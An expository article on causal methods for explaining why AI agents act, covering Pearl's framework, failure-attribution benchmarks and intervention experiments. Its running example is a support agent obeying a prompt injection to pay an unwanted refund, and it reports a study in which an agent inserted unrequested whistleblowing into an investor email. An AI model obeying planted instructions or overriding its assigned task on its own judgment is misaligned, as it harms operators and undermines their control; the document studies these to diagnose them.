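# Causal methods for explaining why an AI agent acted

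## What it means for something to cause an agent's action

Causal methods for explaining AI agents are experimental techniques for finding out what an agent's action depended on. An agent here is a language model that acts in steps, calling tools such as a database search or a payment system and reading the results until a task ends. A run is one complete sequence of its reasoning, actions and tool results, and a log is the stored record of a run. When an agent does something unexpected, people usually read the log or ask the agent for its reasons, but this only tells them what accompanied the action. To learn what the action depended on, an investigator has to change something, run the agent again and compare the outcomes. The theory behind such experiments is older than language models and comes from statistics, computer science and philosophy.

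*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a typical case. A customer-support agent receives a message containing a prompt injection, a planted instruction to ignore its rules and pay a full refund. The agent reads the message, decides to refund, issues the refund through a payment tool and writes the customer a polite confirmation. The company never wanted to pay the refund, and someone asks why the agent issued it.

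Asking what caused an agent's action can mean at least five things. One is whether a particular input caused it, such as whether the agent would have issued the refund without the planted sentence. Another is at which step things went wrong. Shah points out that the call to the payment tool only carries out a decision the agent made one step earlier, so the mistake came before the call. Questions about steps hardly arise for a system that maps one input to one prediction. *From Features to Actions* (2026) distinguishes agents from such systems for this reason, and argues that an explanation of an agent has to cover a whole trajectory of states, actions and observations, because success and failure are properties of the trajectory.

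Someone who asks "why?" may also want a motive. Some agents of an older design, called belief-desire-intention agents, store their goals and beliefs explicitly, so the question has a definite answer. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) builds that answer from the goal an action served, the conditions the agent believed to hold, and its preferences among the alternatives. A language model doesn't store goals and beliefs this way, but one can ask about its internal state, the activations (numbers inside the network) that produced the decision. Explanations by motive and by mechanism need not conflict, since, as *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues, one can describe the same system at either level. Finally, someone may want to know why this model obeys instructions it finds in customers' messages at all. That question is about training, and answering it by experiment would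 mean changing the training rather than the run.

### Three kinds of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of the formal language in which researchers now put such questions. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorted them into three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still labels seeing, doing and imagining:

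- Association, written $P(y \mid x)$: how likely is Y, given that we observe X? What does a symptom tell us about a disease?
- Intervention, written $P(y \mid do(x))$: how likely is Y if we set X to x ourselves? Will my headache go if I take aspirin?
- Counterfactual, written $P(y_x \mid x', y')$: how likely is it that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′? Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?

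No amount of information from one level is enough to answer questions at the level above. First-level information can also be badly misleading. Suppose a company has logs for 1,000 customer messages, of which 200 come from a scammer's template that contains the planted instruction. The greeting "Dear Support Team" opens 180 of those 200 messages and 120 of the 800 ordinary ones. The agent pays out on 90% of messages with the instruction and 5% of those without it, and the greeting has no effect on whether it pays.

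| | With greeting | Refunds | Without greeting | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scammer's template | 180 | 162 | 20 | 18 |
| Ordinary messages | 120 | 6 | 680 | 34 |
| All messages | 300 | 168 (56%) | 700 | 52 (7%) |

The formal greeting does not cause refunds, even though the logs show a refund rate of 56% for messages with it and 7% for messages without it. The template is a confounder, a common cause that makes the greeting and the refund occur together. If an analyst adds the greeting to all 1,000 messages and runs the agent on them, the refund rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 22%. If the analyst removes the greeting from all of them, the rate is still 22%.

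Sometimes one can get the same answer without an experiment, through what Pearl calls adjustment. With Z standing for the confounder,

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z).$$

The formula differs from ordinary conditioning only in its weights. Template messages make up 60% of those with the greeting, which inflates the 56%, and the formula weights them at their true share of 20%. To use it, the analyst must have thought of the template and recorded which messages came from it. The logs must also contain every combination of template and greeting. If all 200 copies had kept the greeting, there would be no template messages without it to compare. The estimate also depends on the assumption that there is no other common cause, which the data cannot test. Pearl notes that a three-variable model of this shape has no testable implications.

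The third level concerns whether a particular refund, paid after the agent received the instruction, would have been paid anyway. Of every 100 runs with the instruction, 90 end in a refund, compared with 5 of every 100 without it. So at most 5 of those 90 refunds would have happened regardless, which means that between 85 (94%) and all 90 depended on the instruction. In medicine the answer remains a range because, as Pearl says, nobody can take patients who have had a drug and see how they would have fared without it. This obstacle looks smaller for an agent, which is software, but how much smaller depends on what counts as a run.

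### A run written as equations

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable of interest, stating how that variable gets its value from its causes and from random noise. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) divides the variables into exogenous ones, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous ones, whose values the equations determine. In its example equation, X = U + Y, X is 5 if Y is 3 and U is 2. The equation works in only one direction, like an assignment in a computer program, so changing Y changes X, but forcing X to some value does not change Y.

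The operation do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged.

Shah writes an agent's run in this form. At step k the agent has a state $s_k$, consisting of its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the descriptions of its tools and all the messages so far. The model draws an action $a_k$ from its distribution over possible actions in that state. The tool returns a result $o_k$. At the end, a scoring function turns the whole run into an outcome y between 0 and 1. With the noise made explicit, the equations are roughly

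$$a_k = f(s_k, U_k), \qquad o_k = g(s_k, a_k, V_k), \qquad s_{k+1} = (s_k, a_k, o_k),$$

where $U_k$ is the random draw that picks one continuation among those the model might have written, and $V_k$ is whatever else affects the tool's reply. In the refund case, $s_1$ contains the customer's message, $a_1$ is the decision to refund, $a_2$ the call to the payment tool, $o_2$ the receipt and $a_3$ the confirmation; y is 1 if the money went out. Deleting the planted sentence is an intervention on $s_1$. Forcing the agent to decline is an intervention on $a_1$. Since each state contains the previous one, a change at any point can reach everything after it.

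Other choices of variables are possible. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) models an agent and its environment with only four variables: the user's prompt, the agent's action, the environment's feedback and the final report. In a model that coarse, deciding to refund and issuing the refund are one variable, so the model can't be used to determine which of the two mattered. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, hold that a causal claim is true or false only relative to a model. They count this as an advantage because it shifts the argument to which model better represents the situation. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, concede that this makes judgments about particular causes partly subjective, but they deny that it makes causation itself wholly subjective.

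Researchers disagree about how to treat the noise term $U_k$ when the prompt changes. One approach, which Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, traces to Chatzi and colleagues and to Ravfogel and colleagues, keeps $U_k$ fixed by using a particular sampling procedure, the Gumbel-max trick. The altered output then tends to stay close to the original. Beckers objects that this approach represents a model that is nondeterministic by design as deterministic, and that it treats the sampling procedure as something one can swap without changing the model. In his view, an actual run carries no information about what other prompts would have produced, so one gets a counterfactual output by running the model on the changed prompt, as many times as necessary.

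The two readings give almost the same result for the refund. On Beckers's reading, there is a 95% chance that the agent would not have paid without the instruction. With shared noise, the chance is 94% if the decision is treated as a single yes-or-no draw. If the agent had refunded 60% of the time without the instruction instead of 5%, the figures would be 40% and 33%, so the choice of reading matters most when the instruction has a modest effect. Beckers's version has a large practical advantage because it only requires querying the model, whereas fixing the noise requires control of the sampler, which users of the most popular commercial models do not have. He also argues that a bias towards similar outputs is unhelpful in explanation, where the aim is to find a small change in the prompt that makes a big difference to the output.

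### What counts as changing one thing

The philosophical view behind these methods is interventionism, which James Woodward has worked out in most detail. It starts from the idea that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way changes E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates this with a barometer. Falling air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm, so the needle predicts the storm, but setting the needle with a randomizing device does not affect the weather.

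Woodward specifies what "in the right way" means with four conditions on an intervention that changes X to test its effect on Y. The intervention must fully control X, so that X's usual causes no longer influence it. It must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X. Its own causes must not affect Y by such a route either. It must leave Y's other causes unchanged, except those on the path from X to Y.

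Changes to a prompt can easily break these rules. Suppose an investigator replaces the planted instruction with a paragraph warning about fraud, and the refunds stop. The warning may have stopped them by itself, so the result doesn't show that the instruction caused them. Or suppose the investigator removes the instruction only from messages about expensive orders, which the agent is reluctant to refund anyway. Then the order's price determines where the investigator intervenes and also separately affects whether the agent gives a refund.

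Critics have long objected that the view is circular, because its definition of an intervention already uses the word "cause". Woodward admits that the view cannot reduce causation to something non-causal. He replies that testing whether X causes Y requires causal knowledge about the intervention, but not about whether X causes Y, and that experiments could hardly teach us anything otherwise. Interventionists also accept that a gardener's failure to water a plant can cause its death, which theories that require a physical process linking cause to effect deny. Similarly, if a rule the company forgot to put in the agent's system prompt would have prevented the refund, interventionists count its absence among the causes.

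Interventions can also separate effects that cancel. For example, the planted sentence might make the agent attempt more refunds but also trigger a fraud filter that blocks as many payments as the sentence adds. Deleting the sentence would then leave the refund rate unchanged, so its total effect would be zero. If the investigator used a second intervention to hold the filter at "clear", deleting the sentence would lower the refund rate. This drop is a direct effect, the change that remains when the investigator holds the intermediate variables fixed.

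### What tends to cause refunds and what caused this one

Philosophers call "planted instructions cause refunds" a claim of type causation, and "this planted instruction caused this refund" a claim of actual, or token, causation. Halpern illustrates the difference with "smoking causes lung cancer" and the claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused the cancer he got last year. A company deciding how to protect its agent needs claims about type causation, while someone investigating a single incident needs claims about actual causation.

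Under the but-for test of actual causation, which lawyers use, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test fails when there is a backup cause. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so the test wrongly implies that Suzy's throw did not cause it to break.

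The structural-equations framework, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* calls the most popular way of connecting causes with counterfactuals, handles such cases by combining interventions. In Halpern's 2015 version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold. First, X = x and the outcome both actually happened. Second, changing X would have prevented the outcome if some set of other variables had been held at their actual values. Third, no smaller part of X = x passes the same test, which excludes irrelevant factors. In the bottle example, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. If we remove Billy's throw instead, the bottle still breaks whichever actual facts we hold fixed, so his throw was not a cause. The earlier definition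 by Halpern and Pearl let the analyst set other variables to values they never had, and needed a further clause to keep Billy's throw from counting as a cause.

An agent's action can also have a backup cause. Suppose the customer had attached a file containing the same instruction as the message, and the agent opens the file only if the message leaves it undecided. If an investigator deletes the instruction from the message, the agent opens the file and pays the refund anyway, so the investigator could wrongly conclude that the message didn't cause the payment. If the investigator instead keeps the file closed, as it was in the actual run, deleting the instruction from the message prevents the refund. Geneticists use the same method when they suspect that one gene stands in for another. They keep the backup gene inactive and then vary the first.

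*From Type to Token*, a 2026 paper on estimating causal effects for single individuals, points out that the definition presupposes a complete model of the case, including equations and background conditions, but offers no method for obtaining one from data. This is a serious gap for patients or economies. It is a smaller gap for an AI agent, because anyone with access to the model can run the function f, even though nobody can write it down in readable form.

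### An early demonstration in a maze

In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2020), Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind proposed making such experiments a routine part of checking AI systems. They worked with small agents that had learned by trial and error to move around two-dimensional grid worlds. An analyst could use a simulator to rewind an episode, change the surroundings or the random seed, and let the agent continue from there. Their six use cases covered confounding, memory, generalization to new situations, counterfactuals, discovering which of two agents leads the other, and tracing the pathway behind a decision.

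The confounding case is the clearest. An agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze and looks for a reward pill at the end of one of the two arms. The floor is either grass or sand. The team trained agent A only in mazes where the type of floor always indicated which arm held the pill, and agent B in mazes with all four combinations of floor and side. They then tested both agents in mazes of the first kind. Both found the pill almost every time, so an analyst who saw only their behaviour would have called them equally competent.

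Next the analysts moved the pill at random, leaving the floor as it was. In a separate test, they set the floor at random. The probabilities below come from 1,000 simulated episodes. Each cell gives two figures, one for each side of the maze or each type of floor.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the pill, observation only | 0.996 / 0.987 | 0.996 / 0.996 |
| Reaches the pill when analysts place it | 0.536 / 0.473 | 0.996 / 0.996 |
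| Takes the turn that goes with the floor when analysts set the floor | 0.996 / 0.987 | 0.515 / 0.497 |

Agent B went to the pill wherever it was. Agent A hardly responded to the pill. The floor determined which way it turned, and it found the pill about half the time because the pill happened to be on that side about half the time. Logs from the original mazes could not have revealed this, however many there were, because the adjustment formula requires data on how the agent behaves when the pill is on the left and the floor is of the "wrong" type, and that combination never occurred in those mazes.

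This evidence is limited because the team had built agent A to have the flaw. Recovering a known answer is a good test of a method, but it is different from finding an unknown fault. Déletang and colleagues also gave no confidence intervals, although sampling error over 1,000 episodes is too small to explain the difference between 0.99 and 0.5. They expected the approach to carry over to language models such as GPT-3, and thought the harder part there would be coming up with the right hypotheses and interventions. An analyst could spot the floor in the maze by eye, but a support agent's system prompt, order records and customer messages may contain hundreds of features that could have the same role as the floor. Déletang and colleagues did not know how to automate the search for the right one.

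## Inferring causes from logs

Analysts looking for the right feature among hundreds usually start with the log, because it already exists. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of how developers make these logs and how analysts use them. Some developers wrap each call to the model or to a tool in code that records its input and output. Others intercept the traffic between the agent and its tools from outside. An entry typically combines fixed fields, such as the time and the model's name, with free text: prompts, replies, and the arguments and results of tool calls. Some logs also contain the agent's written plans and its permissions.

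Wang and colleagues conclude that even detailed logs may not provide enough evidence for the claims analysts base on them. Logs have an obvious gap for causal claims because they record only the one continuation the model wrote in each state, not what it would have written in a slightly different state.

### How a failure gets its label

A person or an LLM judge (a language model that labels logs) reads the log and identifies the step where the run went wrong. Some judges read the whole log at once. Others receive it one step at a time and label each step as the mistake or not. A judge can also do a binary search, picking the half of the log that contains the mistake and then halving that part again until one step is left.

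Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, give a formal version of what the label is supposed to mean. Take a failed run, replace the action $a_t$ with a feasible correct action $\tilde a_t$, keep everything before step t as it was, and let the system carry on from there. If the new run succeeds, step t is a decisive error. The label goes to the earliest one:

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{replacing } a_t \text{ with } \tilde a_t \text{ turns failure into success}\}.$$

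This is the but-for test applied to steps. In practice, annotators and judges estimate from the log what replacing a step would have done, and seldom actually replace it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) mentions AgentLocate, a method whose developers adopt this definition but state that their judge "does not execute" the counterfactual.

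Human labels also depend on conventions. The annotators for *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) left out runs that failed only because a search service kept timing out. When an agent repeated a query that had already failed, they marked every repetition, but not the first attempt, as contributing to the failure. They discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed. Other sensible rules would produce different labels, and annotators often have many errors to choose from. TRAIL, one of the datasets that *CatchBench* (2026) compares, has 841 annotated errors in 148 logs, nearly six per log.

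### The step that does the harm

In the refund run, the payment call moved the money, but the call was almost certain once the agent's messages included the decision to refund. Blocking the call might not have helped, since the agent could have tried again at the next step. The definition above therefore selects the decision. The company most needs to know about the planted instruction, but the definition can never select it because Jin and colleagues allow only the agent's own actions as candidates.

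The two steps are often further apart than this. An ordinary program usually stops with an error message at the point where it breaks. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently, and an early bad decision may have no visible consequences until many steps later.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films two rankings had in common. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table that put *Demon Slayer* tenth in the domestic ranking and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, another agent compared the rankings and wrongly put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the domestic top ten. At step 19, the team answered five, when the correct answer was six. The wrong answer first appears at step 19, but the error that caused it occurred at step 16, and one can see that only by checking the comparison against the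 table from step 12.

One action can also have several sources. In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) describe an airline agent that cancels a booking. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it cancelled, while the customer's first request explains which booking it chose. Their benchmark therefore attaches a specific question to each action, for a total of 1,396 questions. Their system uses small, downloadable models to rank the earlier steps. It found the right source for 64.5% of the questions it was tested on, compared with 60.4% for the best of the leading commercial and open models they compared. They describe this as tracing an action to its visible basis in the log, and distinguish it from causal attribution inside the model that acted.

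### How often readers find the right step

Who&When (2025) is the benchmark that made this a standard task. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, each with a human label for the agent responsible and the decisive step. The best method its creators reported identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in only 14.2%. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), 126 of the runs have at most ten turns, and the other 58 average 52 turns, with a maximum of 130.

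Models have since improved a great deal. On the long runs, *AgenTracer* (2025) reported that GPT-4.1 found the right step 3.4% of the time. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 found the right step 35.7% of the time and the right agent 82.1% of the time. The 2026 paper's percentages for long runs are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests a test set of only 28 runs, so small differences between its models mean little.

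Deng and colleagues compared eight ways of reading logs. Their method, DeFA, first uses a model to map which steps used the output of which earlier steps, then traces suspicious steps backwards and forwards through this map before choosing one. The table gives results for three of the methods, all using the language model GLM-5.2, on Who&When and on 300 text runs from its successor, Who&When Pro.

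| | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Who&When, binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| Who&When, DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |
| Who&When Pro, whole log at once | 67.4% | 69.7% | 89.3% |
| Who&When Pro, binary search | 60.7% | 64.3% | 91.7% |
| Who&When Pro, DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% | 95.3% |

On Who&When, reading the whole log gets close to the labelled step almost as often as DeFA does. DeFA is better at picking the exact step, but this advantage shrinks on long runs, where help would be most valuable. On runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA picked the right step 17.2% of the time.

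Zheng and colleagues suspect that a judge model's activations contain information that doesn't appear in its answers. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to pick out the labelled step. For one small Qwen model on the short runs, the probe was right 47.6% of the time, while the best of three prompting methods reached 14.3%. However, the probe learned from labelled examples and the prompted model did not, so part of the gap may come from the probe learning the annotators' habits.

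Judges do better when they can investigate. *Verifying the Verifiers* studies failures on software tasks, where either the agent or a defective task may be at fault. It measures agreement by kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Humans reached 0.929 with one another, and the best judge, which could run code and tests, reached 0.833. Weaker judges blamed the task too often.

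### Planting the error

All the Who&When scores measure agreement with human annotators. If the annotators were wrong about which step was decisive, a judge that makes the same mistake is scored as correct. *Who&When Pro*, released in July 2026, avoids this by replaying successful runs exactly up to some step and injecting an error there, so the origin of each failure is known. It contains 12,326 failed runs involving text, images and video.

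In each of these runs, the error entered at a known point, and the same beginning led to success when no error was injected. A score on this benchmark is therefore much closer to a measure of how well a method finds causes. The match is imperfect because agents behave partly at random, so a run that succeeded once might have failed on a second attempt even without an injected error.

Planted errors may also be easier for a judge to find than natural ones, because the agent would not have written them. GLM-5.2 found 69.7% of the planted errors when it read the whole log, compared with 17.9% of the labelled steps in Who&When. Run length and noisy human labels may explain some of this difference. Runs classed as intermediate have 6 to 8 steps in Deng and colleagues' sample from Who&When Pro, and 11 to 32 in Who&When. A judge with 80% accuracy on planted errors may therefore not be right about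 80% of the failures in a company's own logs.

### Naming the kind of failure

Many analysts sort failures into a taxonomy to learn what kinds of mistakes agents make. The best known taxonomy, MAST, lists 14 failure modes derived from 150 logs of multi-agent systems. Its categories include ignoring the task specification, stopping too early and incorrect verification (approving wrong output).

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduced HORIZON, which has seven categories of failure: environment, instruction, false assumption, planning error, memory limitation, catastrophic forgetting (losing track of a constraint) and accumulation of earlier errors. They collected more than 3,100 runs on tasks of increasing length and had an LLM judge label the failures. Planning and memory failures became dominant as tasks got longer. On a pilot set of 40 runs, human annotators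 agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.61, and the judge agreed with the human labels at 0.84.

HORIZON lengthened tasks by adding steps or combining several tasks into one. This is an intervention, so it provides good evidence that length causes failure. The labels meant to explain why length causes failure have weaker support, because the categories overlap by design. For example, slightly different versions of a case in which an agent changes permissions on the wrong files appear under instruction, false assumption and planning error. The choice of label matters because different labels suggest different repairs. Wang, Bai and colleagues themselves argue that if a planning failure stems from forgetting, developers should track constraints explicitly rather than train on more planning examples.

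Pakhomov and Nijkamp object to this way of explaining failures because, they argue, someone who reads a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. To show that accumulated errors made an agent fail, one would have to correct the errors in its history, continue the run from the same point and see whether the agent recovers. They want evidence from this kind of intervention for each case, or a method of reading logs that has been validated against cases with such evidence.

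*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that incorrect verification was the MAST label that best separated failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, the label applied to 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it applied to 94% and 50%, so half the successful runs contained the supposed cause of failure. Some of the association also follows from the label's definition, because an agent can approve wrong output only if there is some to approve.

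### The ActBench measurement

Pakhomov and Nijkamp then tried their own observational analysis of ActBench, a collection of agent safety tests with 24,000 runs by 15 models on 300 pairs of tasks. Each pair has a harmless version and a version with a planted attack. Pakhomov and Nijkamp asked which carrier, the place where the agent encounters the planted text, leads to the most unsafe actions.

A fixed rule identified the carrier for 266 pairs. In 225 of them, the carrier was a service response, the data an outside service sends back to the agent. In the other 41, it was the agent's memory, a description of one of its tools or a file in its workspace. None of these three groups reached the protocol's minimum of 30 pairs, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp merged them into one local class.

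| | Service responses | Local sources |
|---|---|---|
| Task pairs | 225 (84.6%) | 41 (15.4%) |
| Attacked runs | 13,500 | 2,460 |
| Successful attacks | 7,810 (84.9%) | 1,389 (15.1%) |
| Share of attacked runs where the attack succeeded | 57.9% | 56.5% |
| Runs where they could locate the planted text | 96.7% | 69.3% |
| Attack success in those runs | 58.5% | 65.8% |

Service responses carried 84.9% of successful attacks, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks used that channel, so one would expect about the same share if the channel made no difference. The 84.9% figure alone is therefore not a good reason to protect that channel first.

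Pakhomov and Nijkamp also adjusted for the type of harmful behaviour and the method of attack. The odds of a successful attack were then 1.15 times as high for service responses as for local sources, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The data therefore fit anything from 37% lower odds to about double the odds. As in the maze, the logs hardly contain the combinations needed for the adjustment. Only one method of attack used both kinds of carrier, with 195 service pairs and 12 local ones, so more runs of the same tasks would not help much.

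In the last row of the table the pattern reverses, and local sources appear more dangerous once the agent has seen the planted text. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp could locate that text in only 69.3% of the local runs, just under the 70% minimum they had set, so the difference may reflect which runs they could find it in. The tasks also differed without any attack, since agents failed 13.5% of the service tasks and 8.8% of the local ones in their harmless versions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp declared the measurement unusable for its original purpose, and whether the carrier matters remains an open question.

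### Causal discovery from many logs

A more ambitious approach uses an algorithm to infer the causal structure from many stored runs. Such algorithms mostly look for pairs of variables that stop being related once a third is accounted for. In the refund example, the greeting and the refund stop being related once the template messages are separated from the ordinary ones. Given a column that records the template, the algorithm would correctly conclude that the greeting has no direct effect on refunds. Without that column, it could easily report that the greeting causes refunds.

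The standard methods therefore assume that the logs include every common cause. They also assume that effects do not cancel exactly, as they did with the fraud filter, and that the same mechanisms operate throughout the data. This last assumption is less plausible for agents, because what a step does depends on a growing history, and developers keep changing prompts and models. The order of events in a log helps, since a later step cannot cause an earlier one.

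Ma and colleagues applied causal discovery to agent logs in 2025, using an algorithm designed for data whose mechanisms shift over time. They reported finding the right step up to 36.2% of the time, while earlier methods on Who&When stayed below 15%. They also reported that changes based on their diagnoses raised task success by 22.4% on average. Claude Opus 5 now finds the right step in 50.8% of the short Who&When runs just by reading them. The accuracy Ma and colleagues reported measures agreement with the same human labels, so it is not evidence that their assumptions held or that the causal structure was correct.

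### What logs are good for

Reading logs takes so little computation that investigators can do it for every run. DeFA, the most accurate method in its comparison, needed about nine model calls per log on average, whereas repeating a long task many times can take far more. Logs also cover rare failures that an investigator might never reproduce. Sometimes the log is the only evidence left, because the provider has withdrawn the model, the website has changed or the agent's action was irreversible. Methods that rerun the agent need more than a transcript, including a way to restore the state of its environment.

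A complete log can also rule out causes. If it shows that the agent never opened the attached file, the instruction in that file cannot have caused the refund. A diagnosis can be useful even without proof that it is right. When Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into a system that rewrites an agent's instructions for spreadsheet work, accuracy on 100 new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's usual failure analysis.

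Logs are most useful for deciding what to test. The ActBench logs could not separate the effect of the carrier from that of the tasks it came with, but they make the missing comparison easy to specify. A researcher could run the agent twice on the same task with the same planted text, placed once in a service response and once in a local file.

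## Changing the prompt or the environment and running the agent again

In the simplest causal experiment on an agent, an investigator reads the log and forms a hypothesis about which feature of the prompt or the environment led to the action. The investigator then edits only that feature, runs the agent many times with and without the edit, and compares how often the action occurs. Everything after the edit can change in response, so the comparison measures the edit's total effect. The comparison missing from the ActBench logs would be an experiment of this kind.

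### How many runs it takes

Suppose the action occurs in a share $\hat p_1$ of $n_1$ runs with the feature and a share $\hat p_0$ of $n_0$ runs without it. The estimated effect is the difference in rates, and an approximate 95% interval for it is

$$(\hat p_1 - \hat p_0) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{\hat p_0(1-\hat p_0)}{n_0}}.$$

In the refund example, the agent issued refunds in 90 of 100 runs with the planted instruction and in 5 of 100 without it, a difference of 85 percentage points, with an interval from 78 to 92. The scammer's template cannot distort this comparison, because the investigator decides which runs contain the instruction.

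Smaller effects need many more runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, the investigator needs about

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_0(1-p_0)\,]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

runs of each version, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. Rare actions are awkward too. If an action never occurs in n runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so 100 runs without a refund are compatible with a refund rate of 3%.

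The interval covers only the agent's randomness in one setting. A different model, or different wording of the same task, may produce a different result.

### The funding email

Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Why did my model do that?* to investigate several kinds of worrying behaviour. This work is now called model forensics, the study of why a model took a concerning action that someone has already detected.

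In Singh and colleagues' most detailed case, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 was asked to make a company's email to investors as compelling as possible before an automated system sent it. Among the company's documents, the agent found a legal review showing that the largest client, with 73% of revenue, was a security agency in Myanmar that used the company's product to track ethnic minorities. In 65% of runs, the agent added a warning about this to the email, which Singh and colleagues call whistleblowing. In most of the others, it improved the pitch without mentioning the finding, and in fewer than 10% it refused the task. An LLM judge classified the runs. Another model, DeepSeek v3.2, never blew the whistle in the same setting.

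When Singh and colleagues replaced the surveillance material with harmless content, whistleblowing fell to 0%. The material therefore triggered the whistleblowing, but it contained several possible reasons for it. In its reasoning, the agent mentioned human rights, the law, the investors' money and the lack of human supervision. Singh and colleagues designed an edit to test each of these, and they also tested whether the agent was trying to protect the company. The last column of the table below shows the result of applying the formula above to the difference between each rate and 65%.

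| Edit | Whistleblowing | Runs of each version needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | |
| Remove the ethical content (the product tracks vehicles, not people) | 35% | 40 |
| Remove the sentence about an automated workflow with rarely reviewed logs | 51% | 190 |
| State that investors face no financial harm | 54% | 310 |
| Add an assessment that the operations are lawful | 56% | 460 |
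| State that disclosure would probably ruin the company | 57% | 580 |
| Move the company from Myanmar to Sweden | 59% | 1,020 |
| State that disclosure would cause the company significant damage | 64% | 36,000 |

Removing the ethical content had by far the largest effect of any single edit, lowering the whistleblowing rate from 65% with the original documents to 35%. Of every 65 runs that ended in whistleblowing with the original documents, at most 35 would have done so without the ethical content, so at least 30 (46%) depended on it. The 35% rate that remained after the edit fits the idea that the agent had several reasons. The rate fell to about 3% only when the investigators combined edits against all the major factors.

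Singh and colleagues also required the agent to write a justification whenever it changed the email. In the whistleblowing runs, at least 96% of the justifications mentioned protecting investors and a similar share mentioned the law, while 84% mentioned ethical concerns. Yet the edits aimed at investors and the law had about a third of the effect of removing the ethical content. Ranking the causes by how often the agent mentioned them would have put them in the wrong order.

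That comparison assumes that both edits removed their targets equally well, which is doubtful. The ethical edit deleted the objectionable facts, while the legal edit added an assurance that the agent could disbelieve. The ethical edit was also incomplete, since 26% of the justifications still included ethical reasons afterward.

Changing the recipient had a larger effect than any of the edits in the table. The agent blew the whistle in 88% of emails to the board, 65% to new investors and 56% to a company considering a takeover. The rate was 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator, 16% for an internal newsletter and 11% for landlords. Singh and colleagues infer that the agent was protecting people who were about to make a financial decision on incomplete information. They argue that a general objection to surveillance would have produced more even rates. However, changing the recipient also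 changes the kind of email the agent is writing. Few people would expect an email to a landlord to discuss the company's clients, so the low rate for landlords may reflect the agent's sense of what belongs in such an email.

### Causes that hide one another

Going by the table, the country hardly matters. Singh and colleagues tested its effect again after removing other reasons for whistleblowing, including the ethical and legal ones. They also varied a sentence in the legal review saying that investor materials described the contract only as "regional security services". This sentence gave the agent a separate reason to speak up, namely that the company was misleading investors.

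| | Myanmar | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence about misleading description kept | 18% | 13% |
| Sentence removed | 19% | 3% |

Removing the sentence made no difference when the company was in Myanmar, and changing the country lowered the whistleblowing rate by only 5 points when the sentence was kept. Making both changes nearly ended the whistleblowing. Either factor alone was enough to keep the rate high, just as Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown hers. An investigator who tried only one edit at a time would have dismissed both causes.

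Statisticians call this an interaction and measure it as a difference between differences. Here the country's effect is 16 points without the sentence and 5 points with it, so the interaction is 11 points. Interactions take many runs to detect. By the formula above, detecting the 16-point difference alone takes about 56 runs per version, but detecting the 11-point interaction with the same reliability takes nearly 290 runs for each of the four versions.

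Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because 12 features that can each be present or absent produce 4,096 versions. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, instead ran many combinations of 12 factors and used a statistical model to estimate each one's effect. In its simplest form, such a model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_{12}x_{12},$$

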